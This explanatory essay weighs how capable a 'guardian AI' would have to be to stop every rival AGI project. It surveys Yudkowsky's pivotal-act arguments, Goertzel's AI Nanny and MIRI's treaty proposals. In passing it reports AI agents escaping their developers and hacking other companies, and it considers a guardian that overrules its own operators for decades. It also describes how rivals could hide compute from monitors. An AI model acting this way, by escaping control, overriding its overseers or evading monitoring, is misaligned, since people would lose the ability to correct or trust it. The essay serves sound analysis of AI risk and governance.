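# How capable a guardian AI must be to stop every rival AGI project

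## What stopping every rival AGI project would involve

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. A guardian AI is an AI meant to prevent anyone else from building or running a dangerous AGI. Several plans for a safe transition to advanced AI, such as AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", include a guardian AI. In these plans, a trusted group builds a trusted system that stops rival projects while people work out how to build more powerful AI safely.

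People want a guardian AI because they fear what a single misaligned AGI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could do. Some researchers think one such system could kill everyone if it became capable enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take roughly this view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and expect AGI to speed its arrival. On this view, anyone who built superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, so one developer's care wouldn't protect people from a careless one elsewhere. Experts disagree about the premise. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The need to stop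 every rival depends on the first misaligned AGI being fatal, because someone who thinks the world would survive it can accept a guardian that occasionally misses a rival.

The ability to build such systems also spreads. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of better training methods. Reaching a given performance takes less computation (the "access effect"), and a fixed budget buys more performance (the "performance effect"). A large investor therefore reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized one follows, and eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the large investor is far ahead. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $400,000 five years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

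Finished models spread faster still. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. This is roughly how long it takes before a lone researcher could run a comparable model, but not necessarily before they could train one, since well-funded companies trained these models. The performance effect may keep a guardian's owners ahead throughout, but if danger begins at some fixed level of capability, their lead does not stop others from reaching it.

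### Finding rivals, stopping them, keeping them stopped

A guardian AI would have to find rival AGI projects, stop them and keep them stopped. Nobody has run one yet, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, have worked out in some detail how governments could do the same work under a treaty.

Scher and colleagues would start looking for rivals by tracking chips, using supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers, inspections and monitoring of power consumption. Projects training at the frontier are the easier kind to find, because they need thousands of specialised chips. One might be in a warehouse that draws as much electricity as a small town, in a country whose chip import records are several thousand units short.

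Small projects are much harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing to develop. Eight H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, cost about a quarter of a million dollars in 2025. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster. It helps that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone who wants to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips. It also helps that the relevant experts are few, perhaps tens of thousands, but this advantage fades as AI systems take over the research, because copies of an AI are considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

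How to stop a project depends on who runs it. A law-abiding company will probably obey a legal order. A state outside the treaty may not, and Scher and colleagues would respond with export controls and sanctions, then escalate to other means of disrupting the work. If such a state starts a large training run despite the sanctions, somebody must disable the data centre before the run finishes. They might have little time if the state already has a stock of AI chips, but if the world had scrapped its chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

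Keeping rivals stopped may be the hardest part of the job, because staff take their knowledge elsewhere and chips change hands. The draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps), requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allows no cluster larger than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. It also restricts research, because better algorithms would let fewer chips do the same training. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. The guardian would then be on its way to policing home computers, which the drafters call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

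Progress can also jump with a single invention. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Criminalising frontier research would slow it down. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

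### Level and margin

The question of how capable a guardian must be has two parts. The first is what absolute level of ability a system needs to do a task at all. The second is how far the guardian must exceed its rivals, and the people behind them, to stop them reliably. Counting the chips that leave a factory takes a certain level of competence when nobody is hiding them. The skill needed to find a cluster that its owners have split across six buildings, with its power use passed off as a smelter's, depends on how good the owners are at hiding it.

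A guardian can have a large margin over its rivals and still lack the level of capability it needs, or have the level without enough margin. A guardian far cleverer than anyone alive might need to stop a mediocre researcher with eight chips in a basement. If nothing in the available data distinguishes that basement from its neighbours, the guardian's margin won't help find it. The guardian would need a new way of detecting computation, and whether it can invent one depends on its level. A guardian that can break into any network in use today has the level, but a rival whose own AI is nearly as good at securing networks might keep it out.

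That second case is close to the present market. Epoch AI put the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models at 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A guardian built on the best closed model, facing rivals who use the best open one, would have about that large a lead unless it also took away the rivals' AI helpers. Unlike the capability that a fixed task requires, this lead changes whenever someone releases a model.

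### How superhuman is superhuman

"Superhuman" covers an enormous range, so this section distinguishes two levels by what a system can do. A modestly superhuman AI is better than the best humans at most intellectual work, but anything it can do, large, well-funded human organisations could also do in a few years. A strongly superhuman AI can do engineering or strategy that humanity as a whole could not do in the time available.

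*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo 2023) offers a scale for these levels of capability. A "t-AGI" beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A "(t,n)-AGI" beats any group of n humans who work together for time t. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which outdoes the whole human population working together for a year and is strongly superhuman by any reading. A modestly superhuman system might beat any individual given a year but lose to ten thousand people working together for three years. A system that outdoes every company and government agency, but not humanity as a whole, falls between modestly and strongly superhuman.

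Tasks at the same point on the scale may not be equally hard for AI. A commenter on Ngo's post said that summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month. The commenter expected AI to find the design work far harder, because it means building up concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, though he expected it to master them closer together than one might think. A guardian could well be able to read every shipping record on Earth years before it could design a new detector.

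Greater ability also comes in different forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes three:

- Speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and suits tasks that split into parallel parts.
- Quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

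Speed, many copies and better thinking help with different tasks. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. Organisations can be slow despite their combined brainpower. When somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, the company reacts about as fast as the nearest employee. Watching a million data feeds therefore seems to need many copies, answering an attack that unfolds in minutes seems to need speed, and the basement problem may need better thinking. Bostrom adds that each form of ability could eventually produce the others, but a guardian with a deadline may not have time to wait for that.

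### Pivotal acts

Much of the writing about guardians uses the term "pivotal act". It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI risk writer most closely associated with MIRI, and from Arbital, a website where he set out background reading on AI alignment. Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a forum post written because people kept misusing the term, quotes the definition: "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later."

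Arbital's *Pivotal act* calls the phrase a "guarded term", one that readers should take care not to stretch, because supporters of a project that turns out to matter less than they hoped are tempted to argue that it is still indirectly relevant. For example, a paper on driverless trucks might affect unemployment, which might affect economic growth, then relations between countries, and then the chance of an AI arms race. If such chains count, nearly any research qualifies, including research chosen because it was easy to finish.

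The same article compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. Dealing 1% slower is not, and neither is a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though that card is highly desirable. A joker prevents any ace from ever appearing, which Arbital calls hugely significant but not necessarily good.

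A guardian could be either of those last two cards. If it blocks all advanced AI for ever, it is the joker. If it blocks rivals only for a while, it is pivotal only if the pause changes the outcome that follows. Arbital lists preventing "the origin of all hostile superintelligences" as a potential pivotal act, "in the nice case, only temporarily". It lists a world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

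One commenter on Raemon's post objected that the term "pivotal act" pushes people towards heroic single actions, whereas a nuclear power plant gets most of its safety from layers of defence across the whole system. Another replied that AGI is too new for such general rules to settle much, and that vague plans feel hopeful mainly because nobody has to work out the steps. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky denies that there is any "weak pivotal act", meaning one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out.

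### A servant or a sovereign

A guardian might be a genie or a sovereign. Bostrom's genie "carries out a high level command, then waits for another" (*Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group). Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes this kind of system as following a series of human orders, each limited in scope and achievable with a bounded amount of effort. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, pursuing goals that may reach far into the future.

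A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, but a task-directed AGI needs only enough power for its task, so its makers could in principle make it no more capable than that. They could also answer its questions before and during the work, and they would not have to teach it the whole of human values. According to Arbital, building a task-directed AGI instead of a sovereign might reduce the safety problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

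Limiting the system's power is a separate problem. More power helps with almost any goal, so the drive to acquire it would appear throughout the system's planning, and the designers would have to counter it each time. Arbital's *Limited AGI* adds that a general intelligence has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that its designers could set to different strengths. The same presumably applies to thinking about hidden data centres, so a system that can outwit the people hiding them has probably learned a lot about outwitting people in general.

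Guarding also may not be a task in the required sense. Unlike "Shut down this cluster", "Make sure nobody ever builds a dangerous AGI" has no end, and it rewards extra effort indefinitely, which bounded tasks should avoid. The operators could divide the work into shorter periods, say a year each, and give a new order for each one. That keeps humans in charge, but it makes the guardian slower than a rival that doesn't wait for approval. In the discussion below Arbital's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system which needs human input for every medium- or long-term decision soon becomes impractical. The people who give the approval also control an extraordinary tool year after year, and Arbital counts that constant temptation as the obvious disadvantage of the design.

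### How long the delay must last

Destroying every chip factory on Earth would be an enormous act, and it would only delay rival projects, because people would rebuild the factories. One commenter on Raemon's post argued that a six-year delay is enough if some other plan would bring lasting safety provided that humanity survives six years after the first AGI. Otherwise, the delay gains only six years. The commenter preferred acts that allow a delay of whatever length proves necessary, since forecasts of when people will manage something very new are often wrong. Another commenter favoured a ten-year delay in which to solve alignment, on the theory that the problem gets much easier once people know what AGI looks like.

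Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short, so they want a treaty that can last for decades. Their plan also includes alignment research, and they suggest lifting the restrictions once the field has, among other things, spent several years successfully solving its problems. They also estimate how long weaker measures would hold off competitors. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the pause on others, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

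The longer a guardian has to serve, the more capable it must be, because it must be able to stop the rivals of its last year as well as those of its first. If it fails to hold back research, and the computation needed to build AGI keeps falling threefold a year, a project in year ten will need about 1/59,000 of the computation that the same project needed at the start. A system that could easily stop every rival for six months might be unable to do so for twenty years.

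Even a perfect guardian may provide less time than it seems to. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024), a forum post, describes a nearly ideal case, in which a group of people with artificially enhanced intelligence build a limited AI that removes all outside competition for good. The AI uploads them, so that they live as software with unlimited time to think, and they can launch a sovereign by majority vote. Then the newest and cleverest members notice that the latest enhancement has changed their values. The others could find out any day and vote to disenfranchise them, so their best chance of keeping a say is to persuade everyone to launch soon, with a design that nobody has properly checked.

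The post also gives a more everyday example, in which a launch needs a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One side has the votes today, but the other side grows every year through ordinary politics, so the shrinking majority has a reason to launch before it loses the two-thirds it needs.

Haste is a problem here because flaws in such designs can stay hidden for a long time. The post's example is a prominent proposal for what a sovereign should aim at. It would give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and this flaw went unnoticed for many years. The author originally wrote in the title that "a Pivotal Act AI" might not buy a lot of time, and a commenter objected that an act which doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Others pointed out that Arbital's definition requires only a drastic rise in the chance of a good outcome. The author changed the title anyway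 to avoid implying that launching the limited AI had been a good thing.

This is weak evidence, because it is a single invented scenario. It shows that internal pressure could use up the time, but not how likely that is or how fast it would happen. Making the guardian better at finding and stopping rivals would not remove the pressure to hurry, which comes from the people who give it orders. A guardian that refused to allow any launch for fifty years, whatever the vote, would remove much of the incentive to rush. But it would be much closer to a sovereign than a servant, because it would be overruling its own operators for all that time.

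## The case that only a strongly superhuman AI could do it

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, makes the best-known case that a guardian would have to be far more capable than any human. Points 4 to 7 cover what it would take to stop other developers, and point 11 covers how an AI could learn to do it.

### From spreading technology to a superhuman guardian

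The argument starts from the spread of hardware and know-how. GPUs, the graphics chips on which developers train most AI systems, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to, followed by ever weaker groups. The four-month lag of open-weight models suggests that two years is, if anything, too long. But those models can't destroy the world, and the lag could be different for models that can.

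Yudkowsky argues that if the leading developers all hold back, they only postpone this deadline. The one exception he allows is a complete worldwide halt to hardware and software progress. He writes that building only weak, harmless systems doesn't help either. A sponge is very safe, but building one does not prevent Facebook AI Research, Meta's research lab, from destroying the world six months later.

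Somebody has to use an AGI to stop the rival projects while only a few developers have one. In a written conversation with Richard Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky estimated that this period would last three months to two years in the best case. The rivals don't want to be stopped, and they are "on roughly the same level as you". If people could stop them by existing means, people could do it today. Since they can't, they need a system that does things people could not work out for themselves and were not close to working out. Yudkowsky denies that such a system could be passively safe, meaning safe because it is too weak to do much harm whatever its goals.

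According to point 11, the guardian also can't learn this job by practising it. An AI can master a game by playing it millions of times, but a million failed attempts at inventing a new technology would be too expensive. An AI couldn't fail a thousand times at destroying the world's GPUs either, because people would notice. The guardian would need a lot of general intelligence to apply what it learned on cheaper and safer tasks to one it had never done.

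The premise about restraint is the easiest to attack. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that one lab declares on its own terms to get others to stop, and ends if nobody else joins. The lab's researchers would work on alignment and products in the meantime. Irving admits that the lab would have to judge the others' response from ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to act on. A conditional pause might bring in two or three big competitors, but it would not stop a developer who never wanted to join or whom nobody has heard of, and one such developer is enough for Yudkowsky's argument.

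Eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team went through the whole list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Point 6, that someone must perform a pivotal act, was among those they disagreed with most. They accepted that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but not that a few actors must do so through a single unilateral act. One suggested that cooperation between Western labs might be enough, or might at least buy time. The team was split on point 7, that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act. Three of the four comments expressed agreement under certain conditions, such as if the act must "prevent any other AGI from coming into existence". The fourth expressed disagreement because there might be a technical solution that doesn't need an AI with much general-purpose agency.

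A guardian has to meet something close to that standard, so the conditional agreement counts partly in Yudkowsky's favour. But the votes came from eight colleagues at one company four years ago, and their list of cruxes is more useful. One crux is whether global cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work. Someone who thinks it isn't that difficult has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

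Even if every premise is right, point 7 rules out only a guardian that is too weak to be dangerous. An AI somewhat better than the best humans at hacking and strategy could be very dangerous without being strongly superhuman. To show that the guardian must be strongly superhuman, Yudkowsky needs an estimate of how much power the job takes, which he gets from an example about GPUs.

### Burning all the GPUs

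The example is an AI that destroys every GPU in the world. In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI might design nanosystems, machines built on the scale of molecules, that copy themselves in the open air and melt only GPUs. It would have to invent machines that nobody knows how to make and get someone or something to make the first ones. The machines would then have to spread around the planet, recognise GPUs, and leave people alone. Yudkowsky notes that the incredibly complicated environment they would work in makes the act needlessly difficult to align.

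He does not advocate it. Every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable to discuss, so he chose one he could honestly disown when somebody was outraged. He calls it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" needed. He also told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, one that would be easier to align, but did not say what it was.

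An overestimate is an upper bound. Arbital's principle of minimality tells designers to look at all the acts that would be enough and choose the one that needs the least cognitive ability. Write c(a) for the capability that an act a requires. The guardian then needs

c* = the smallest c(a) among all acts a that would be enough.

If burning all the GPUs would be enough, c* is at most c(burning all the GPUs). Yudkowsky himself treats the example as an overestimate, because otherwise it would be the minimal act and therefore the right answer, and he could not deny wanting to do it. But c* could be anywhere below that level, so the example doesn't show whether a much less capable AI would also be enough.

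The argument therefore depends entirely on the word "mild", which places the minimum just under the bound. Yudkowsky supports it by saying that the undisclosed act needs power of about the same order, which nobody else can check.

The example also may not be an upper bound on the ability a guardian needs. Like destroying the chip factories, burning the chips once would only delay rivals. To hold them back for decades, the nanosystems would have to stay active all that time, and somebody would have to update them whenever developers moved to a new kind of chip. That might take more ability than the burning itself.

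Rob Bensinger of MIRI restated the wider case premise by premise in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). He treats the ability to build nanotechnology as "the rough capability level needed" to pause the spread of AGI indefinitely. This is a much stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, which is that such an ability would be enough. The stronger claim requires a reason to think that nothing less capable would work, and the GPU example doesn't provide one.

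### How much better than a human

Yudkowsky came closest to naming a minimum capability in the same conversation with Ngo. He suspected that an AI would have to be "noticeably better than a human at nanoengineering" to carry out a large enough act. Otherwise, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to do it directly. He could think of nothing that "somebody just barely smarter than a human" could do to change the situation, except build a fully aligned AI. He ruled that out as circular, because an AI that people could trust with that job would already have to be aligned.

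The deadline makes "noticeably better than a human" a demanding standard, though the phrase sounds closer to modestly superhuman than to strongly superhuman. In an unpublished draft from 2017, Bensinger and a colleague at MIRI guessed how likely various human projects were to develop nanotechnology good enough to give its owner a decisive advantage, assuming no further advances in AI. They called the numbers rough and intuitive.

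| Project | Time allowed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion and top researchers | 10 years | 15% |
| $10 billion and top researchers | 25 years | 40% |
| $20 billion and top researchers | 50 years | 85% |
| Fifty copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, in five teams with support staff | 25 years | 50% |

If these guesses are roughly right, a human project with only two years would almost certainly fail. An AI that could reliably succeed in two years would be strongly superhuman, because it would be doing engineering that even a very well-funded organisation, and probably humanity as a whole, could not do in that time. An AI with fifty years would need to be no better than a good human project. Bensinger says he doesn't think nanotechnology takes qualitatively superhuman thinking, and that people are just short of time.

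He also thinks the first AGIs, the weakest systems that can do science like a productive human scientist, could not perform a pivotal act, but that developers could build far more powerful ones within a few years. He thinks humanity is very likely to destroy itself within five years of inventing the first AGIs, and possibly within three months. The leading developer would therefore have to develop its first AGI into a guardian before a competitor's AGI caused a disaster.

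People disagree about how long this interval lasts. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that he expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world. In a later exchange over one of MIRI's public statements, a critic argued that a three-year window with near-human AIs would make the outlook much more complicated, and estimated that a takeover would be about a third as likely in that case. A defender of the statement replied that people who plan to use the window are too confident about what it will look like. A long window makes it more plausible that a weaker guardian would be enough, because the guardian would have years to work and its owners would have years to improve it.

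More intelligence may not shorten the work as much as the argument requires. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* disputes the idea that a superintelligence could produce working nanobots on its first attempt. If that's right, a guardian would need laboratories, materials and several rounds of experiments. It might need fewer rounds than people would, but each one would take time, and rivals could notice or catch up. The view that only a strongly superhuman AI could do it may therefore be too optimistic, because even that AI might not finish in time.

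Yudkowsky's threshold also concerns a single field. He told Ngo that if designing nanofactories were the same kind of problem as predicting how proteins fold, people could perhaps do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure system. He doubted that the two problems were so similar. But he counted a narrow nanoengineering AI that never learned to understand the wider world among the more plausible miracles that anyone could specify in advance.

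He said something similar about mathematics. If a machine-checkable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would immediately switch to building an AI that could find it, and he thought a fairly shallow system might prove a famous open conjecture. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, but the proof did not stop anyone from building AGI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code to 76,000.

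This fits what Yudkowsky told Ngo, that he knew of no pivotal act consisting only of mathematics. It also means that superhuman performance in some field is weak evidence of how close anyone is to building a guardian. That depends on which abilities the least demanding sufficient act requires, and nobody has published a list of them.

### "Why not do it now?"

Yudkowsky uses the dilemma in point 7 against almost any proposal for a weak pivotal act. If humans can already perform the act, they should do it now instead of waiting for AI. If they can't, an AI that can is not weak. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* likewise concluded that an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment can't do anything that a committed group of humans couldn't do without it.

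The word "can" is ambiguous here, because people may be able to do each part of a job but not at the scale or speed required. Suppose that watching every large computing cluster on Earth took two million trained inspectors working in shifts. People can do each inspection, but no government is going to hire two million inspectors. An AI that was only as good as an average inspector, and cheap to run, could do the whole job. Speed matters too. A security team that needs a month to trace an intruder is no use against an attack that ends in an hour, but a system that does the same work in ten minutes might help.

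Yudkowsky's dilemma holds only if AI adds nothing but better ideas. AI might also add labour and speed, or make known methods cheaper, and some supporters of the strong view accept this. Bensinger thinks people could readily pause AI progress if they could "run a thousand copies of your top researchers at 1000x speed". Such a group would do a million researcher-years of thinking in a year, and would finish the thinking part of a 25-year project in about nine days.

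A defender of point 7 could fairly reply that a group like this is not weak, even if none of its members is cleverer than a human. The group as a whole would probably be strongly superhuman, and nobody should assume it would be passively safe. But the strong view then requires only that a guardian get more done than people could in the time available, not that it think better than they do.

Yudkowsky said the main obstacle is political. When Ngo suggested monitoring all potential AGI projects, Yudkowsky replied that countries would not agree to it, or would agree only to a version too weak to work once the know-how had spread. He added, "The AI isn't doing much work here either". Ngo also suggested using arguments strong enough to persuade the key decision-makers. Yudkowsky classed this as superhuman manipulation, which he considers just about the worst thing to try to align.

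Whether this answer works depends on who is trying to stop the rival projects. A company can't send inspectors into its competitors' data centres, so even two million free inspectors wouldn't help it. They could help a government, which can inspect any data centre in its own territory but may well lack the staff. The dilemma is therefore much stronger against a lone company facing its equals than against a state policing companies it can already inspect. Two great powers that refuse to let each other's inspectors in are closer to the company's position.

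### If nobody has named one

Yudkowsky says nobody has named a weak pivotal act because "nothing like that exists." He sees no reason why one should exist, and he says in point 11 that people have looked for one.

The failure to find a weak pivotal act is evidence that none exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a weak pivotal act exists, and thinks that if it did, people would have had an 80% chance of finding and publishing it by now. Since nobody has published one, the chance that one exists falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the search had only a 40% chance of success, it falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%. Both probabilities are far too high to justify flatly denying that a weak pivotal act exists.

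There are reasons to think the search was poor. The people looking came largely from one small community. They also had a motive to keep quiet about what they found, because Yudkowsky expects every pivotal act to sound outrageous. He kept his own preferred act to himself, and others may have done the same, so the published acts may be a poor sample of the acts people have thought of.

Commenters on *AGI Ruin* made similar complaints. One asked how anyone could be so confident of a negative. A reply pointed out that labs have similar plans, so an AI able to disrupt other labs' plans should be able to disrupt its owner's too, which would include taking complete control of the owner's data centre. This is a good argument that the AI would be dangerous, but a weaker one about how intelligent it must be, because an inspector with a court order can also get complete control of a data centre.

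Someone has argued that anyone who knows how to stop all future AGIs without destroying the world has, in a sense, already solved alignment. That seems wrong, because people can stop a rival's project by confiscating its chips without knowing anything about how to give an AI good goals.

Another commenter thought the necessary acts might be much more mundane than using nanobots, such as talking to the leaders of the top AI labs. The response was that AI has large benefits, there are many competitors, and cheating is hard to detect. Somebody would have to stop the existing labs and every new company that could persuade an investor, which would mean eliminating the whole field of AI research. The mundane acts fail for the reason Yudkowsky gave at the start, which is that they deal with today's leaders while the technology spreads to others.

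Supporters of pivotal acts have described at least one alternative to burning GPUs. An aligned AGI would help develop fast emulations of human brains, and the emulated people would use their extra time to build a fully aligned superintelligence. Nobody would need to interfere physically with a rival unless it was about to destroy the world. The plan depends on a large enough lead and on an AI that is superhumanly persuasive without deceiving anyone, so it is no easier than nanotechnology and may be harder. Advocates of the strong view have offered two acts, both far beyond present human ability. That could be because no weak act exists, or because people who expect the job to need enormous power mostly think of powerful ways to do it.

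### MIRI's turn to treaties

MIRI no longer puts its hopes in an AI that performs a pivotal act. According to its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), it changed strategy in 2024 and has since worked to tell policymakers and the public why the world needs a halt. In spring 2026 it published an article in *The Hill* urging the US government to lead one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction.

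*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how Anthropic discovered that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state, and how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and hacked other companies. A guardian with that ability would be about a match for the states it might have to stop, which by point 7 is not good enough. Yet systems around this level were already escaping from their developers. If the strong view is right, a guardian would have to be a good deal more capable than these systems.

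MIRI's researchers changed course because they doubt that anyone can align a capable enough AI in time. They have not lowered their estimate of what such an AI would need to do. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to using early AGIs to solve alignment. Early AGIs may not be good enough to do it quickly, and better ones would carry more risk of catastrophe before the work was finished. MIRI's researchers also don't expect defence to make stopping rivals unnecessary. *AI governance to avoid extinction*, from MIRI's governance team, is pessimistic about plans that rely on defensive technology, because some weapons, such as biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against.

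The turn to treaties does change what the capability claim covers, however. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement, which involves no guardian AI, would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today. So on MIRI's own account, humans can already stop every rival, and the answer to "why not do it now?" is that governments don't want to. Point 4 of *AGI Ruin* already made an exception for a complete worldwide halt. But the monitoring that Yudkowsky dismissed in 2021 as politically infeasible is now close to the centre of MIRI's plan, in which the United States and China would check on each other.

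The strong view survives only as a conditional claim that if the major governments won't act, an AI that has to stop rival projects without them must be strongly superhuman. Even this assumes that no easier act would work, which neither the GPU example nor the failed search establishes. It also depends on the date, because rivals need fewer chips every year. Scher and colleagues warn that further progress in AI could make their agreement inadequate, so if governments wait too long, inspections may no longer be enough.

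## The case that a modestly superhuman AI would be enough

Yudkowsky has in mind a guardian that starts with no authority and few helpers. A guardian that started with cameras everywhere and control of the world's robots might need much less intelligence. Ben Goertzel proposed such a system, the AI Nanny, in 2011. Alexey Turchin, Nick Bostrom and Richard Ngo have since described ways of watching or restraining people that might need even less intelligence.

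### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wanted to delay the Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow, until people had worked out how to make it go well. His argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, people can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
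3. People become less and less able to monitor new technology and prevent disasters.
4. A nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
5. Holding back new technology permanently, or for a very long time, is undesirable.

Goertzel thinks the first four are likely and calls the fifth a value judgement. He is less firm about the fifth in a later article, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), where he also considers a nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently.

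The nanny in the 2011 essay has general intelligence "somewhat above the human level". It is connected to worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world. It controls a huge number of robots and has links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings. Its goals include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, preventing any technology that would threaten its work, and ceding control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary. It has strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose.

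Goertzel calls this system "mildly superhuman", but his own comparison suggests it would be strongly superhuman. He puts the nanny perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. No number of chimpanzees could ever build a radio, and an AI that far above people could likewise do things that no human organisation could match. Elsewhere in the essay he writes of turning a "slightly superhuman" AGI into a nanny, which is a much weaker system. The essay supports the case for a modestly superhuman AI only if the nanny could do its job at that lower level.

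If the nanny lost its surveillance, it would be no better able to find eight chips in a basement than any other clever outsider. If it lost its robots and its links to buildings instead, it could find the basement but would have to ask the police to go in. If it kept both but was only as intelligent as a competent official, and ran in as many copies as the work required, it would still see most of what happened and could still cut the power or lock the door. Oscar Cunningham made the same point in a comment on Althaus's *LINK* (2011), a forum post about the essay, writing that with all those robots and connections, "you only need mildly intelligent systems to do a lot of good."

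The extra intelligence matters most for understanding what the cameras show. To the objection that the nanny might not recognise a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it, Goertzel replies that the nanny would be like a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. This is the one place where his argument relies on the gap between humans and apes, and the comparison is too favourable to the nanny because the chimps have no AI to help them. A rival project probably would, unless the nanny had already taken it away. If the project still had its AI, the size of the nanny's advantage would depend on how good that AI was.

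### Power before intelligence

Somebody would have to give the nanny its cameras and robots. Goertzel accepts that this would require a world government, "sort of". Either one party would install the nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. He thinks such cooperation would become easier once leaders saw how serious the risks were.

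Goertzel is therefore asking how intelligent a system must be to guard a world it already controls, while Yudkowsky means one that must stop rivals in a world it doesn't control. Both could be right, because taking control may require far more ability than keeping it. If governments did not grant a nanny AI the powers it needs, it would have to gain them on its own, and Goertzel gives no reason in his essay to think that a mildly superhuman system could.

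Timing is also a problem. One reader of the essay expected several human-level AGIs, some of them warlike, to appear at about the same time, and saw no reason why the nanny would be the most powerful. A worldwide network of cameras and robots takes years to install, and until it is finished the nanny is only one AGI among several.

Once installed, the nanny would keep its lead by holding everyone else back, since it could not raise its own intelligence quickly. That works until somebody evades its controls. Goertzel comes close to conceding this when he discusses an argument by Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel thinks the argument applies to AIs competing with rough equals, so he exempts the nanny unless someone evades its defences and builds an AI as powerful as it is. Unlike the nanny, such a rival would be free to improve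 itself further.

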